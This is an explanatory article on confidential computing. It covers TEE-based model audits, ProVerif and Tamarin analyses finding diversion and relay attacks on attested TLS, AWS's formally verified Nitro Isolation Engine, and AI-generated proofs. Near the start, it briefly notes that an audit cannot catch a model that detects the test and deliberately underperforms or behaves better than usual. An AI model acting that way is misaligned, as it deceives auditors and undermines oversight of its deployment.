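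These overheads are a poor guide to the overhead of an audit on current hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times. NVIDIA later measured losses of a few percent, which suggests that the GPU's protection itself would add much less overhead than the fivefold estimate.

The attestation from the first stage proves that the compressed model came from the original, but the two can differ in accuracy. An auditor who tests the compressed model shouldn't apply its score to the original without checking how much the compression changed. With enough GPU memory, the auditor could test the model that users will get.

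A verified score is also only as informative as the benchmark. The design would catch a developer who passes the test with one model and then serves another, but not a model that detects the test and deliberately does badly or behaves better than usual, because the weights and hashes would be the same in testing and in deployment.

The parties also have to trust the TEE's manufacturer, which is Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each reader can rely on the one they trust. This makes a score harder to fake, but it puts the secret weights and questions on every platform, so an attacker can steal both by breaking any one of them.

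## 2023 to 2026: formal analysis finds attacks on attestation protocols

The AI services above send evidence to their clients as part of a longer exchange of messages. Even if every message carries a valid signature, the client can still end up talking to the wrong machine. ProVerif and Tamarin search for such failures.

Researchers first applied these tools to the steps by which SGX and TDX produce evidence. The early models covered only the attestation protocol. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* also modelled the initialisation phase that comes before it. With that phase included, integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed when only the components in Intel's claimed trusted computing base were trusted. Other researchers, including a team from Intel, have adopted the models for further analysis.

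### SPDM and an attack that crosses modes

SPDM connects a host to a device such as a GPU. It takes many of its ideas from TLS 1.3 but has more complex rules about message order. When Cremers, Dax and Naska (2022) studied it, the specification and the open-source code were public but included no significant security analysis.

*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023) presents the first formal models of SPDM's three modes, built in Tamarin. One mode lets a device prove its identity and report its measurements. The other two set up an encrypted session, one using certificates and the other using a key that both sides already share.

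Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) then put all the modes into a single model, so that Tamarin could also explore how they interact. It found a cross-protocol attack, which uses one mode to defeat another and lets an attacker on the network completely break authentication in the pre-shared key mode. The researchers carried out the attack on SPDM's reference implementation and reported it to the developers. DMTF, the industry body behind the standard, registered it as a vulnerability with a severity of 9 out of 10. The researchers' proposed fixes have since been adopted.

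The attack probably doesn't threaten the GPU sessions described earlier. In those sessions, the confidential VM and the GPU exchange public values to agree on new keys, and the GPU has a certificate from NVIDIA, which fits SPDM's certificate mode. The GPU would be exposed only if it also accepted pre-shared keys, which is hard for outsiders to check because NVIDIA's firmware is closed. The host carries every message between the VM and the GPU, so it has the position a network attacker needs.

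### Three places to put the evidence

Attested TLS combines TLS with remote attestation. Without attestation, a TLS 1.3 connection starts roughly like this:

1. The client sends a random number and a public value gˣ, which it computes from a secret x.
2. The server replies with gʸ. Both sides can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, but someone who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot.
3. The server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a name such as cloud.example.com.
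4. The server signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
5. Each side sends a final message that confirms what it has seen. Both then derive the keys that encrypt the application's data.

Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, sorts the designs for attested TLS by when the server's hardware signs the evidence:

| | Before the handshake | During the handshake | After the handshake |
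|---|---|---|---|
| How the evidence travels | In a certificate made in advance | In the handshake messages | Over the finished connection |
| What has to change | How servers get certificates, and the software above TLS | TLS itself, and the software above it | Only the software above TLS |
| Attacks known in April 2026 | Replay, diversion | Diversion, relay | None |

In a replay attack, the attacker presents old evidence that no longer describes the machine. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the client to a machine other than the intended one. In a relay attack, the attacker fetches new evidence from a genuine TEE and presents it as its own, while the client's connection ends at the attacker's machine.

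### A diversion attack, message by message

Suppose the clinic wants to reach its AI provider at cloud.example.com. The attacker controls the network and has the attestation key of one machine anywhere in the world. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) defines diversion attacks in terms of this attacker and gives Foreshadow as an example of how to get such a key.

Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, found the attack in an IETF draft that sends evidence during the handshake. It works as follows:

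1. The clinic sends gˣ and a nonce n for the attestation. The attacker redirects the connection to the compromised machine.
2. That machine picks its own secret y and replies with gʸ. It now shares gˣʸ with the clinic.
3. The machine makes a TLS key pair, and the attacker uses the stolen attestation key to sign this evidence:

   evidence = sign(attestation key, n ‖ H(public TLS key) ‖ m)

Here ‖ joins two values, and m is the measurement the clinic expects, but the machine is running something else.
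4. The machine sends the evidence where an ordinary server would send a certificate from a certificate authority.
5. It signs the messages exchanged so far with its private TLS key.
6. The clinic checks the nonce, the manufacturer's certificate for the attestation key, the signature on the evidence, the measurement, the hash of the TLS key and the signature on the messages. All the checks pass, so the clinic sends its patient scans.

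None of these checks involves the provider's name. The cause is easier to see by comparing a normal certificate with evidence, leaving out the nonce:

certificate = sign(authority's key, name ‖ public key)

evidence = sign(attestation key, measurement ‖ public key)

The draft replaced the certificate, which ties a key to a name, with evidence, which ties a key to a piece of software. This left the client with no proof of whose server it had reached. With ordinary TLS, the attacker would also have needed the provider's private key, which they could not get by breaking into an unrelated machine.

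A milder version of the attack needs no stolen key. The attacker redirects the clinic to a genuine TEE running the same software in another data centre. That software still protects the scans from the machine's operator, but the clinic may have chosen its provider for legal reasons or because it trusts that provider's physical security.

The obvious fix is to send both a certificate and evidence, but this requires changing TLS, because the message that carries the server's signature can't be extended to hold a second signature. The VM also needs the certificate's private key. In some systems, a key broker releases this key to any machine with the right measurement. In those systems, the attacker can show the forged evidence to the broker, get the provider's key, and impersonate the provider completely.

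### The goals in ProVerif

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) formally analyzes two protocols, the IETF draft and Intel's RA-TLS. RA-TLS also replaces the ordinary certificate with evidence, but the server creates the evidence before the client connects, so it can't contain the client's nonce.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) divides its security goals into goals for attestation, goals for TLS, and goals for the combination. In the ProVerif models, the attacker can learn the server's long-term key, its TLS key for the attested connection or its attestation key, and can exploit weak cryptography. Most goals list the leaks after which they no longer have to hold. For example, the integrity of evidence doesn't have to hold if the attestation key leaks.

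The goals that bind evidence to a connection allow no such excuses. They have this form, where e is a piece of evidence and k and k′ are keys:

client(e, k) and server(e, k′) ⟹ k = k′

If the client accepts evidence e on a connection with key k, and the TEE produced e on a connection with key k′, the two connections must be the same. A relay attack breaks this rule because the attacker shares k with the client and k′ with the TEE.

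| Goal | RA-TLS | IETF draft | IETF draft with the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the evidence | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The attestation key, TLS key and client's encryption key are protected | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The server is the one the client meant to reach | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The evidence is bound to the shared secret gˣʸ | Fails | Fails | Holds |
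| The evidence is bound to the handshake's encryption key | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The evidence is bound to the key that encrypts application data | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Both sides agree on all the attestation and TLS details | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Sardar tested five repairs to the draft, including a second signature message and a separate message for the evidence. All five restored server authentication, but only the one in the table also bound the evidence to secrets from the handshake. None bound the evidence to the key for application data.

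The models assume that the client has the right reference values and public keys, that the hardware measures software correctly, and that the software doesn't change after measurement. These assumptions limit what a successful proof would mean, but they make the attacks more convincing, because the attacks work even when the assumptions hold. Sardar reports in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the IETF and the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group have acknowledged the diversion attacks.

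An SGX enclave's evidence doesn't cover the ordinary program that calls the enclave. *PRA-TLS*, by Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), extends RA-TLS with a background program that measures the caller. They used Tamarin to show that the protocol meets its security requirements under their attack model. But the protocol requires trust in the Linux kernel, which SGX was designed to make unnecessary.

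### Relay attacks on seven kinds of binding

The later analysis starts from a version of the protocol in which the diversion attacks are already fixed, to see whether relay attacks remain. They do. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list seven values that a server could put into its evidence to bind it to a connection during the handshake, and ProVerif found all seven insecure:

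| Value in the evidence | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing, before a revision |
| Client's attestation nonce | No product named |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | No product named |
| Server's public TLS key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and public TLS key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, the Consortium's sample code, Meta's revised specification |
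| Attestation nonce, public TLS key and early exporter | An early version of the IETF draft |

The first three values do not prevent a relay attack because the attacker can pass them on. If the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine TEE, receive evidence that contains it, and send that evidence to the client, without stealing anything from the TEE.

Including the server's public TLS key in the evidence makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs the matching private key. If that key has leaked, the attacker can forward the clinic's nonce to the genuine TEE and get valid evidence for the public key. It then picks its own secret for the key exchange with the clinic and signs the messages with the stolen key. The clinic's checks all pass, but the connection ends at the attacker's machine. The attack works because the evidence ties the TEE to a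 signing key, while the encryption depends on gˣʸ, and the attacker chose one of the two exponents.

#### Why the shared secret stops a relay

In *Separate but Together*, Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025) had already proposed TLS+RA, a design that puts a hash of the shared secret into the evidence. An example shows why this helps, using small numbers where real systems use numbers far too large to guess. In the example, g = 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23.

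The clinic picks x = 6 and sends 5⁶ = 8. The TEE picks y = 15 and sends 5¹⁵ = 19. An attacker in the middle picks a = 3 and sends 5³ = 10 to both. The clinic then computes its shared secret as 10⁶ = 6, and the TEE computes 10¹⁵ = 5. The TEE's evidence contains the hash of 5, but the clinic expects the hash of 6, so it closes the connection. Stealing the TLS signing key doesn't help the attacker, because it changes neither shared secret.

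The attacker could try to make the secrets match by sending the value 1 to both sides, since 1 raised to any power is 1. A sound implementation rejects such values.

#### Why the handshake comes too early

Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels of binding. Level 1 binds the evidence to the shared secret. Level 2 binds it to the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages. This key also depends on the first message from each side. Level 3 binds the evidence to the key that encrypts the client's application data, such as a prompt. Each higher level implies the lower ones.

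None of the seven values in the table reaches even level 1. The researchers propose a repair that reaches level 2, but they think level 3 may be impossible during the handshake. TLS computes the application key from a record of the handshake that includes the server's certificate message. If that message carries the evidence, reaching level 3 would require the evidence to contain a value that depends on the evidence itself.

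### How serious is CVE-2026-33697?

The researchers told a vendor about the relay attacks in October 2025. On 26 March 2026, the flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for running joint computations inside confidential VMs, received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

*TLS and TEEs*, a response by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accepts the analysis but points out that the attacker must first extract the TLS key from the TEE. Cocos AI creates a new key inside the TEE for every connection, so the attacker would have to steal it during the handshake. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory that quickly can probably read the customer's data too, without a relay.

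That is a good reason to consider the attack narrow for Cocos AI, but it doesn't apply to every service. Some keys last for months, and some reach the TEE from a cloud provider's systems, where the provider could copy them. Weinhold and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. If a bug like that leaked a long-lived key, an attacker could carry out relay attacks until someone replaced the key.

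An attacker may also be able to guess a key that never leaked, if it was generated from poorly random numbers. Sardar and colleagues mention a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return such numbers while reporting success. They don't show that it weakened any particular attested TLS product. Still, a valid signature on the evidence doesn't prove that the guest created its TLS key properly.

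#### What the makers did

Cocos AI planned to adopt the researchers' level 2 repair, explore attestation after the handshake, and formally analyse any new design before deploying it. It also admitted that its client sends the nonce in the field that normally holds the server's hostname, and replaces the standard certificate check with its own code. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each rated 9.1. One concerned its verifier for AMD evidence, which could accept evidence whose free bytes were empty or missing, so nothing bound that evidence to the connection.

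In July 2026, Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast software runs containers in confidential VMs, published an advisory about relay attacks. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable.

They said the same of Meta's Private Processing. In April, Sardar had described Meta's evidence as bound only to the client's TLS random number. Meta's revised specification adds the server's public key, so an attacker now has to obtain the private key as well. This is a real improvement, though it doesn't meet the researchers' standard. Their list of published advisories includes none from Meta. Trail of Bits had missed this flaw in its review, which Sardar attributes to the lack of formal methods.

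The Consortium's project archived its sample code in July, and the IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. Privasys, a smaller vendor, switched to post-handshake attestation in early September, one day after publishing its own advisories.

The researchers' totals overstate the problem. They count 14 published entries, but three describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and five describe one kind of flaw in different Privasys repositories. The highest-rated entry concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted container images, a flaw that better channel binding wouldn't fix. Their conclusion that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing is also poorly supported, because they based it on a comparison of severity scores, and two of the hardware attacks they compared have no score.

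### Does the fault lie in the hardware?

Some press coverage was broader than the findings. The SC Magazine UK headline *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* could suggest that attestation itself had failed. Van Lare (2026) replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the attestation evidence is genuine and the TEEs still isolate data. He argues that the fault lies in how some protocols bind evidence to a connection. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software.

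He is right about relay attacks. They don't contradict the proofs about Arm's firmware or VeriSMo, because those proofs concern what happens inside the machine. A customer whose TEE is sound but whose attestation protocol is flawed needs to replace only the protocol.

Diversion attacks are harder to separate from hardware failures, because the damaging version requires an attestation key stolen from a machine whose protection has failed. The protocol's flaw is that a key leaked from any one machine can endanger every client until the manufacturer revokes that machine's certificate.

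Van Lare recommends a different order, in which the customer first attests each TEE, then gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and finally uses that secret to set up the connection. An attacker who can't produce acceptable evidence wouldn't receive the secret and so couldn't connect. But an attacker with a stolen attestation key could produce that evidence and would receive the secret, just as it would receive the provider's key from a broker. The secret also has to reach the TEE over a protected channel, which needs the same binding as any other.

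### SEAT and attestation after the handshake

The first IETF draft went to the TLS working group, which has a process for deciding when a proposal needs formal analysis. Sardar and colleagues reported the diversion attacks to that group in February 2025. The work later moved to a new group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Sardar describes SEAT as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter.

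One of the competing proposals put to SEAT keeps evidence in the handshake and adds the option to attest again later. Sardar and colleagues object that the proposal's binding still contains no shared secret. If the later attestation stops a relay attack, they see no reason to keep the complicated earlier step.

The other proposal leaves the handshake alone:

1. The client and server set up an ordinary TLS connection, and the client checks the server's certificate.
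2. The client sends a nonce over this connection and asks for evidence.
3. The server replies with the evidence and a signature, using an existing TLS mechanism that ties such replies to the current connection.
4. The client checks the reply before it sends anything secret. It can ask again whenever it likes.

The application key exists by this time, so level 3 binding is possible in principle. Repeated requests also help on long connections, but they reveal a later break-in only if the TEE measures its software while that software is running.

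The main argument for attesting during the handshake is speed. Weinhold and colleagues tested their TLS+RA design on AMD SEV-SNP, where producing a report took 6 milliseconds. With a network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, the handshake took about 5% longer than with plain TLS. Attesting afterwards needed twice as many round trips, and more than doubled the setup time once the delay reached 10 milliseconds. This difference would matter for a service that opens many short connections, but less for an AI service that keeps a connection open and takes seconds to write each answer.

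As of April 2026, nobody had published an attack on the post-handshake draft, but its formal analysis was still in progress. A lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of security than a proof, especially for a newer design that fewer people have had time to study.

### TLSLatch: attesting the key exchange from outside

Both SEAT proposals require changes to the software at each end. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied NVIDIA's GPUs) proposes TLSLatch, a system that instead adds one program next to the server and another next to the client. The application, its certificates and its TLS library stay unchanged.

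The program on the server runs inside the confidential VM and watches the VM's network traffic. When the TLS library sends its public value Y = gʸ, the program records Y, checks that it belongs to an active local connection, and requests evidence that contains this hash:

b = H(server label, type of key exchange, Y)

The program on the client sends the first TLS message and holds everything after it. It computes b from the Y that arrived on its own connection. If the evidence matches, it releases the held messages and stops intercepting traffic, so later traffic flows at normal speed. Otherwise, it discards the held messages.

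Y is public, so an attacker can copy it, but the copy is useless without y. If the attacker forwards the TEE's Y, the clinic encrypts with gˣʸ, which the attacker can't compute. If the attacker sends its own value, it doesn't match the evidence. In the toy example, the attacker would have to send either 19, without knowing that y = 15, or 10, which the TEE never attested. The binding still depends on a private value staying inside the TEE, as it does with a signing key, but this value is different for every connection.

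Gu, Chen and colleagues prove a bound for an attacker who controls the network and has stolen the private key for the server's certificate. If a request contains a random secret of ℓ bits, the probability that the client releases it and the attacker recovers it is at most

2^(−ℓ) + a negligible term

The first term is the chance of guessing the secret, and the second covers the chance that the cryptography is broken. For a 128-bit secret, both should be far too small to matter.

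This is a proof on paper, and it relies heavily on the assumption that the VM's kernel, the TLS library and the TLSLatch program generate y properly and keep it inside the VM. It also assumes that the attacker has no TEE of its own that passes the client's checks and reveals requests. The proof covers only full handshakes, so the client has to turn off TLS session resumption and early data. Later requests on the same connection rely on the original check.

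The prototype's server runs on hardware from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon. For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 57% to 66% less time than an existing system that puts the application's TLS connection inside a second, attested one. TLSLatch also has a faster batch mode that checks many connections together afterward, so a client using it may learn about an attack only after sending its data.

The designs protect against different stolen keys, and the support for each claim varies:

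| Design | Attacker has only the server's TLS signing key | Attacker has only another machine's attestation key | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn IETF draft | Relay works | Diversion works | Attacks found with ProVerif |
| TLS+RA | Relay should fail | Certificate check should stop it | Written argument |
| Post-handshake draft | Relay should fail | Certificate check should stop it | Formal analysis in progress |
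| TLSLatch | Relay fails under the stated assumptions | Certificate check should stop it | Written proof for the signing key only |

An attacker with both keys can defeat all four by impersonating the named server and signing false evidence. A list of approved machines, like the log that Meta now keeps, would limit the damage if the stolen attestation key came from a machine outside the list. The list wouldn't help if the key came from one of the provider's own machines, or if a dishonest provider had put the compromised machine on the list.

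## December 2025 to June 2026: a cloud hypervisor component ships with a proof

A client that checks evidence correctly still depends on the remote machine to keep its virtual machines apart. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps virtual machines apart on its Arm servers and comes with a machine-checked proof. AWS released it with the M9g and M9gd instances, the first to use its 192-core Graviton5 processor. *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut in new M9g and M9gd* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the launch date as 10 June 2026. The engine is always on, so customers don't have to turn it on.

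### A small component beneath the hypervisor

AWS has used its Nitro Hypervisor to isolate customers from each other since 2017. The hypervisor also contains device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS, and its developers did not write it with verification in mind. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how the company moved the isolation code into a separate component written in Rust. This component is a separation kernel, a term John Rushby introduced in 1981 for a minimal program that divides a machine into compartments and leaves all other decisions to the rest of the software.

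The hypervisor still decides when to create a VM, how much memory to give it and when to run it, but it no longer has the privilege to carry out these decisions. To give a VM another page of memory, it has to send a request to the engine, which checks the request and then changes the second-stage page tables. A guest's own page tables translate a program's addresses into what the guest treats as physical addresses, and the second-stage tables translate those into real ones, so whoever controls the second stage decides which memory each VM can reach.

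The engine also controls access to the VMs' registers and devices, and it erases a VM's memory before another VM can use it. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls the engine the only component in the system that mediates access to customer data.

AWS describes this as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Columbia Engineering described SeKVM, a research hypervisor with its own proof, in similar words in 2021, so AWS's claim holds only for commercial clouds. "Verified hypervisor" also overstates the result, because the proof covers the engine but not the Nitro Hypervisor above it. The design is meant to ensure that a bug in the Nitro Hypervisor no longer exposes a customer's data.

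### Who the customer has to trust

Arm's RMM does much the same job as the engine, but customers rent a hardware TEE to avoid having to trust the cloud provider. The clinic in the earlier examples trusted AMD's chip and firmware instead of the host. On Graviton5, AWS supplies the processor, the engine, the hypervisor and the proof, and also operates the data center.

If the clinic moved its VM to such a server, the engine should protect the scans from another customer who found a bug in the hypervisor, and from an AWS employee who could misuse the hypervisor but not replace the engine. It would not protect them from AWS as a company, which could install a different engine.

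AWS addresses this last concern with rules and procedures. According to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), the servers have no remote login or shell, the service terms restrict operator access, and AWS logs every use of its administrative interfaces. AWS also states that its hosts run only tested and signed software, and that no employee can put code on them directly. NCC Group reviewed the design behind such claims in late 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) presented the results in May 2023, more than two years before AWS announced the engine.

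This may well be enough for a customer who mainly fears other tenants or a single rogue employee, but it isn't enough for one with a legal or commercial reason to exclude AWS itself.

### Giving Rust a meaning in logic

The proof uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that, like Coq, checks each step with a small core program. A proof about a Rust program needs a mathematical definition of what the program does, so AWS defined μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of Rust that leaves out features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which function to call while it runs. AWS defined each μRust operation directly as a function in Isabelle's logic. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* notes that the proof assistant lets users add their own syntax, so the team could write Rust-like code inside its specifications.

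Every function gets a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds when the function starts, the function must finish without a runtime error and in a state that satisfies the postcondition. This requirement, called total correctness, rules out infinite loops and memory errors as well as wrong results.

#### Contracts about one piece of memory

AWS writes the contracts in separation logic, which describes memory in pieces. The formula p ↦ v means that the code owns address p and that p holds the value v. The symbol ∗ joins two pieces that don't overlap. A central rule, for a piece of code c and any separate piece of memory F, is:

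if {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ F} c {Q ∗ F}

Suppose a function erases a page, with the contract {page ↦ old data} erase {page ↦ zeros}. If F stands for the memory of every other VM on the server, the rule implies that erasing the page leaves that memory unchanged, even though the contract doesn't list the other VMs.

The real contracts are much longer. Amazon Science shows the one for a guest's virtual processor that calls the engine to turn itself on. The processor must already be on to make the call, so the engine should return the error "already on" and change nothing else. This contract takes a large block of formulas, mostly because the engine must pass several other checks before returning that error.

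#### Working backward from the result

To prove that code meets its contract, the team starts from the postcondition and works backward. For each operation, it computes the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the operation to be safe and give the right result. It then shows that the contract's precondition implies the weakest precondition.

Amazon Science's example is the addition x + y, which must not overflow. In a hypervisor, an overflow can defeat a memory check. Suppose addresses run from 0 to 255, and a function accepts a memory request only if its end, start + length, is at most 200. If a malicious caller requests start = 250 and length = 10, the sum is 260, which an 8-bit computer may wrap around to 4. The check then passes, although the requested memory is outside the permitted range.

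The weakest precondition of the addition includes:

start + length ≤ 255

If the contract lets the caller send any numbers, it doesn't imply this condition. The proof fails until the programmer adds a check before the addition.

AWS published its tools for this work in 2025 as AutoCorrode, an open-source library for Isabelle. The library includes the definition of μRust, the separation logic, and a set of automatic proof procedures called Crush, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoCorrode*, a copy of the project's description. Other teams can use the library for their own systems code without access to the engine.

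### Confidentiality and integrity

AWS proved confidentiality separately from functional correctness. The team first wrote a simpler specification in which each call to the engine happens in a single step, and connected it to the detailed contracts by refinement. It then proved a form of noninterference, with exceptions for releases of information that the specification permits.

Amazon Science gives an example of a leak that this property rules out. Two machines hold the same value in their public registers but different values in their private ones. A program tests the private register and, depending on the result, writes 1 to the public register. The public registers now differ, so anyone who reads them learns something about the private value.

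As with Komodo, the theorem's strength depends on the formal list of permitted releases and the definition of what the observer sees.

Integrity takes a simpler form here than in Komodo, which compared two runs for integrity as well. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls it a safety property, meaning that one can check it along a single run. For an operation on VM i that takes the machine from state s to s′, and any other VM j:

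private state of j in s′ = private state of j in s

By itself, this does not restrict what the hypervisor can do to VM j through an operation on j. Preventing a hostile hypervisor from altering the clinic's VM through calls about that VM depends on the detailed contracts and the checks they require.

### Separate proofs for the locks

A 192-core server can run the engine on many cores at once. The engine uses locks to stop two cores from changing the same data at the same time, and reasoning about that data is valid only if the locks work. AWS proved these parts with other tools: Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs, and Verus, which the VeriSMo team also used. Mulligan lists the parts as ticket locks, which serve waiting cores in order of arrival, mutexes, and barriers, where cores wait for each other.

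Parno (2026) reported in August, in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, that key components of the engine are verified with Verus. The overall theorem therefore combines results from at least three tools, and someone has to check that the property proved of a lock in one tool matches the property assumed in another. Amazon Science left its account of how the team reasons about concurrent code for a later article.

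### What the proof covers so far

AWS's descriptions of the coverage vary. Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Saidi, an AWS vice president, wrote at the June launch that isolation holds "across all possible system behaviors", but the same article limits today's verification to the calls that start, run and tear down a VM. Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave the most exact account, in the abstract of their talk at ITP 2026, a conference on interactive theorem proving:

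| Part of the engine | Status of the proof |
|---|---|
| Core calls for managing VMs | Covered |
| Power management for guests | Covered |
| Various utility calls | Covered |
| Handling of aborts | Partly covered |
| Management of PCI devices | Still to come |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Still to come |

An abort happens when, for example, a guest accesses an address that has no valid translation. The processor stops the guest and hands control to more privileged software, which has to determine what operation the guest was attempting. The virtual interrupt controller signals a guest when a timer expires or a device has data for it.

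The abstract also uses the phrase "all operations" before it gives this list. The phrase may refer only to the verified operations, so customers should rely on the list.

#### Why the missing devices matter

The noninterference proof is extended to a whole run by induction, which has a gap wherever a step is an unverified call. Real VMs have network and storage devices, so most of them probably depend on some of the unverified code. Testing has to show that this code preserves the conditions the rest of the proof relies on.

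The danger is greatest with devices, such as AI accelerators, that access memory without going through the processor's page tables. A separate set of tables, which the server's software also has to manage, limits what each device can reach. Suppose the clinic's VM owns pages 100 to 199, another customer owns pages 200 to 299, and the clinic's accelerator is mistakenly given an entry that points to page 250. The accelerator can then read or overwrite the other customer's data, even though the second-stage tables for both VMs are correct and every proved call meets its contract.

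When the clinic gives up a page, the engine erases it before another VM gets it. But if the accelerator keeps its access a moment too long, it can read whatever the new owner writes there.

According to Wilson's slides, the Nitro design enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators, but nothing in the list from ITP 2026 suggests that this has been proved. For AI work, a proof about PCI devices would probably be the most valuable addition AWS could make, though the accelerator's own firmware would remain unverified, as with NVIDIA's GPUs.

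### What AWS assumes

Saidi gives two examples of the proof's assumptions, a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, and refers readers to a white paper for the details. Mulligan adds that the results hold only if the modelling assumptions are accurate. These cover a lot of ground:

- **The compiler.** As with the RMM proof, the theorem concerns the source code and not the machine code that runs.
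- **The meaning of μRust.** The definition in Isabelle must agree with what Rust does. The team generated executable code from its specifications and used it to test whether the engine conforms to them. A test of this kind can find disagreements but can't exclude them.
- **The processor.** The proof includes a specification of the Graviton5 architecture. A bug like the one behind Foreshadow would violate it without making any theorem false.
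- **The proof assistant.** seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists two assumptions for that kernel's proof that apply to anything proved in Isabelle/HOL. The logic must be consistent, and the prover must check the proof correctly. Isabelle keeps the code that can create theorems small for this reason, and this is the least worrying item here.

AWS deals with side channels outside the model mostly through how it allocates hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of an older instance type with 16 virtual processors, which gets eight physical cores to itself. Other instances have fewer ways to spy on it because they never share its cores.

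### What outsiders can check

At the June launch, AWS said it planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and formal proofs, but it had not yet done so. AutoCorrode was already public, and attendees of a tutorial at PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, could work through examples taken from the engine's proofs. Outsiders can use these materials to judge the method, but not to confirm that AWS proved the right statements about the right code.

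A customer also cannot check which engine is running. Wilson describes attestation for Nitro Enclaves, where a customer can verify the code in a small isolated environment, and for machine images, where the evidence identifies the customer's own operating system and software. He does not describe any for the engine beneath them. The clinic could confirm that its VM started from the right image, but it would have to take AWS's word that the server was running the verified build.

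Sanctum solved this problem in principle in 2016 by having the boot code measure the monitor and certify a key for it. AWS could publish a hash of each verified build and have the server's security chip sign a report that includes the hash. The signature would still come from AWS, but it would put a specific claim about each server on record. AMD customers now get signed evidence about firmware that has no public proof, while Graviton5 customers get a component with a public proof but no signed evidence that their server is running it.

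### What such a proof costs

Mulligan counted about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and by June 2026 there were 330,000. The line count is a poor measure of assurance because many of the lines are specifications of the processor, the engine's calls and the security properties. Someone has to read at least some of these specifications to know what the theorem means. By comparison, the security specification for Arm's RMM prototype had only about 200 lines.

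According to Amazon Science, an ordinary laptop could check the quarter-million-line version in half an hour. Writing the proofs takes much more effort. None of the launch announcements gives a figure in person-years, but proof-to-code ratios from other projects give some idea of the scale. *Verus* (2024) reports 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code across several systems, or about five to one. The ratio was about seven to one for Komodo and about two to one for VeriSMo.

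The expense continues after release, because each new feature brings new things to prove. AWS has promised to maintain its proofs as it changes the engine. The best argument that this is worth the money is seL4, a verified microkernel whose proof was about as long as AWS's when it was first announced. Amazon Science reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code.

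### Proofs written by AI

Since late 2025, researchers have reported quick progress in using AI to write proofs about systems code. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) tested AutoRocq, an agent that consults the proof assistant Rocq as it builds a proof, and reported that it proved 30.9% of the lemmas (intermediate theorems) taken from a standard collection of test programs. The agent also proved 12 lemmas about memory-management code in the Linux kernel, compared with two to ten for the other tools.

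Two projects then turned to seL4, which uses the same proof assistant as AWS. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents AutoReal, which takes a theorem with its surrounding context and writes a complete proof script. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows why asking a language model directly could fail. On one seL4 theorem, the models' proofs were wrong, and several rounds of feeding the error messages back did not fix them. The researchers' system works in smaller steps:

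1. A language model trained for the task proposes several next steps in the proof.
2. Fixed rules repair common mistakes in the proposals.
3. The system ranks the remaining partial proofs by how probable the model considers them, continues from the best, and repeats.

By July 2026, a general-purpose model could prove far more. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 used a set of tools and rules called Aria to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, the logic that AWS used for its locks. It also proved all 217 lemmas that verify parts of Rust's standard library, including a mutex, and all 318 in another collection, of which earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

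Aria accepts a proof only when the proof assistant's core has checked it, and also makes sure that the agent hasn't dropped any part of the task. An AI-written proof that passes these checks deserves as much trust as a human-written one, because neither requires trusting its author.

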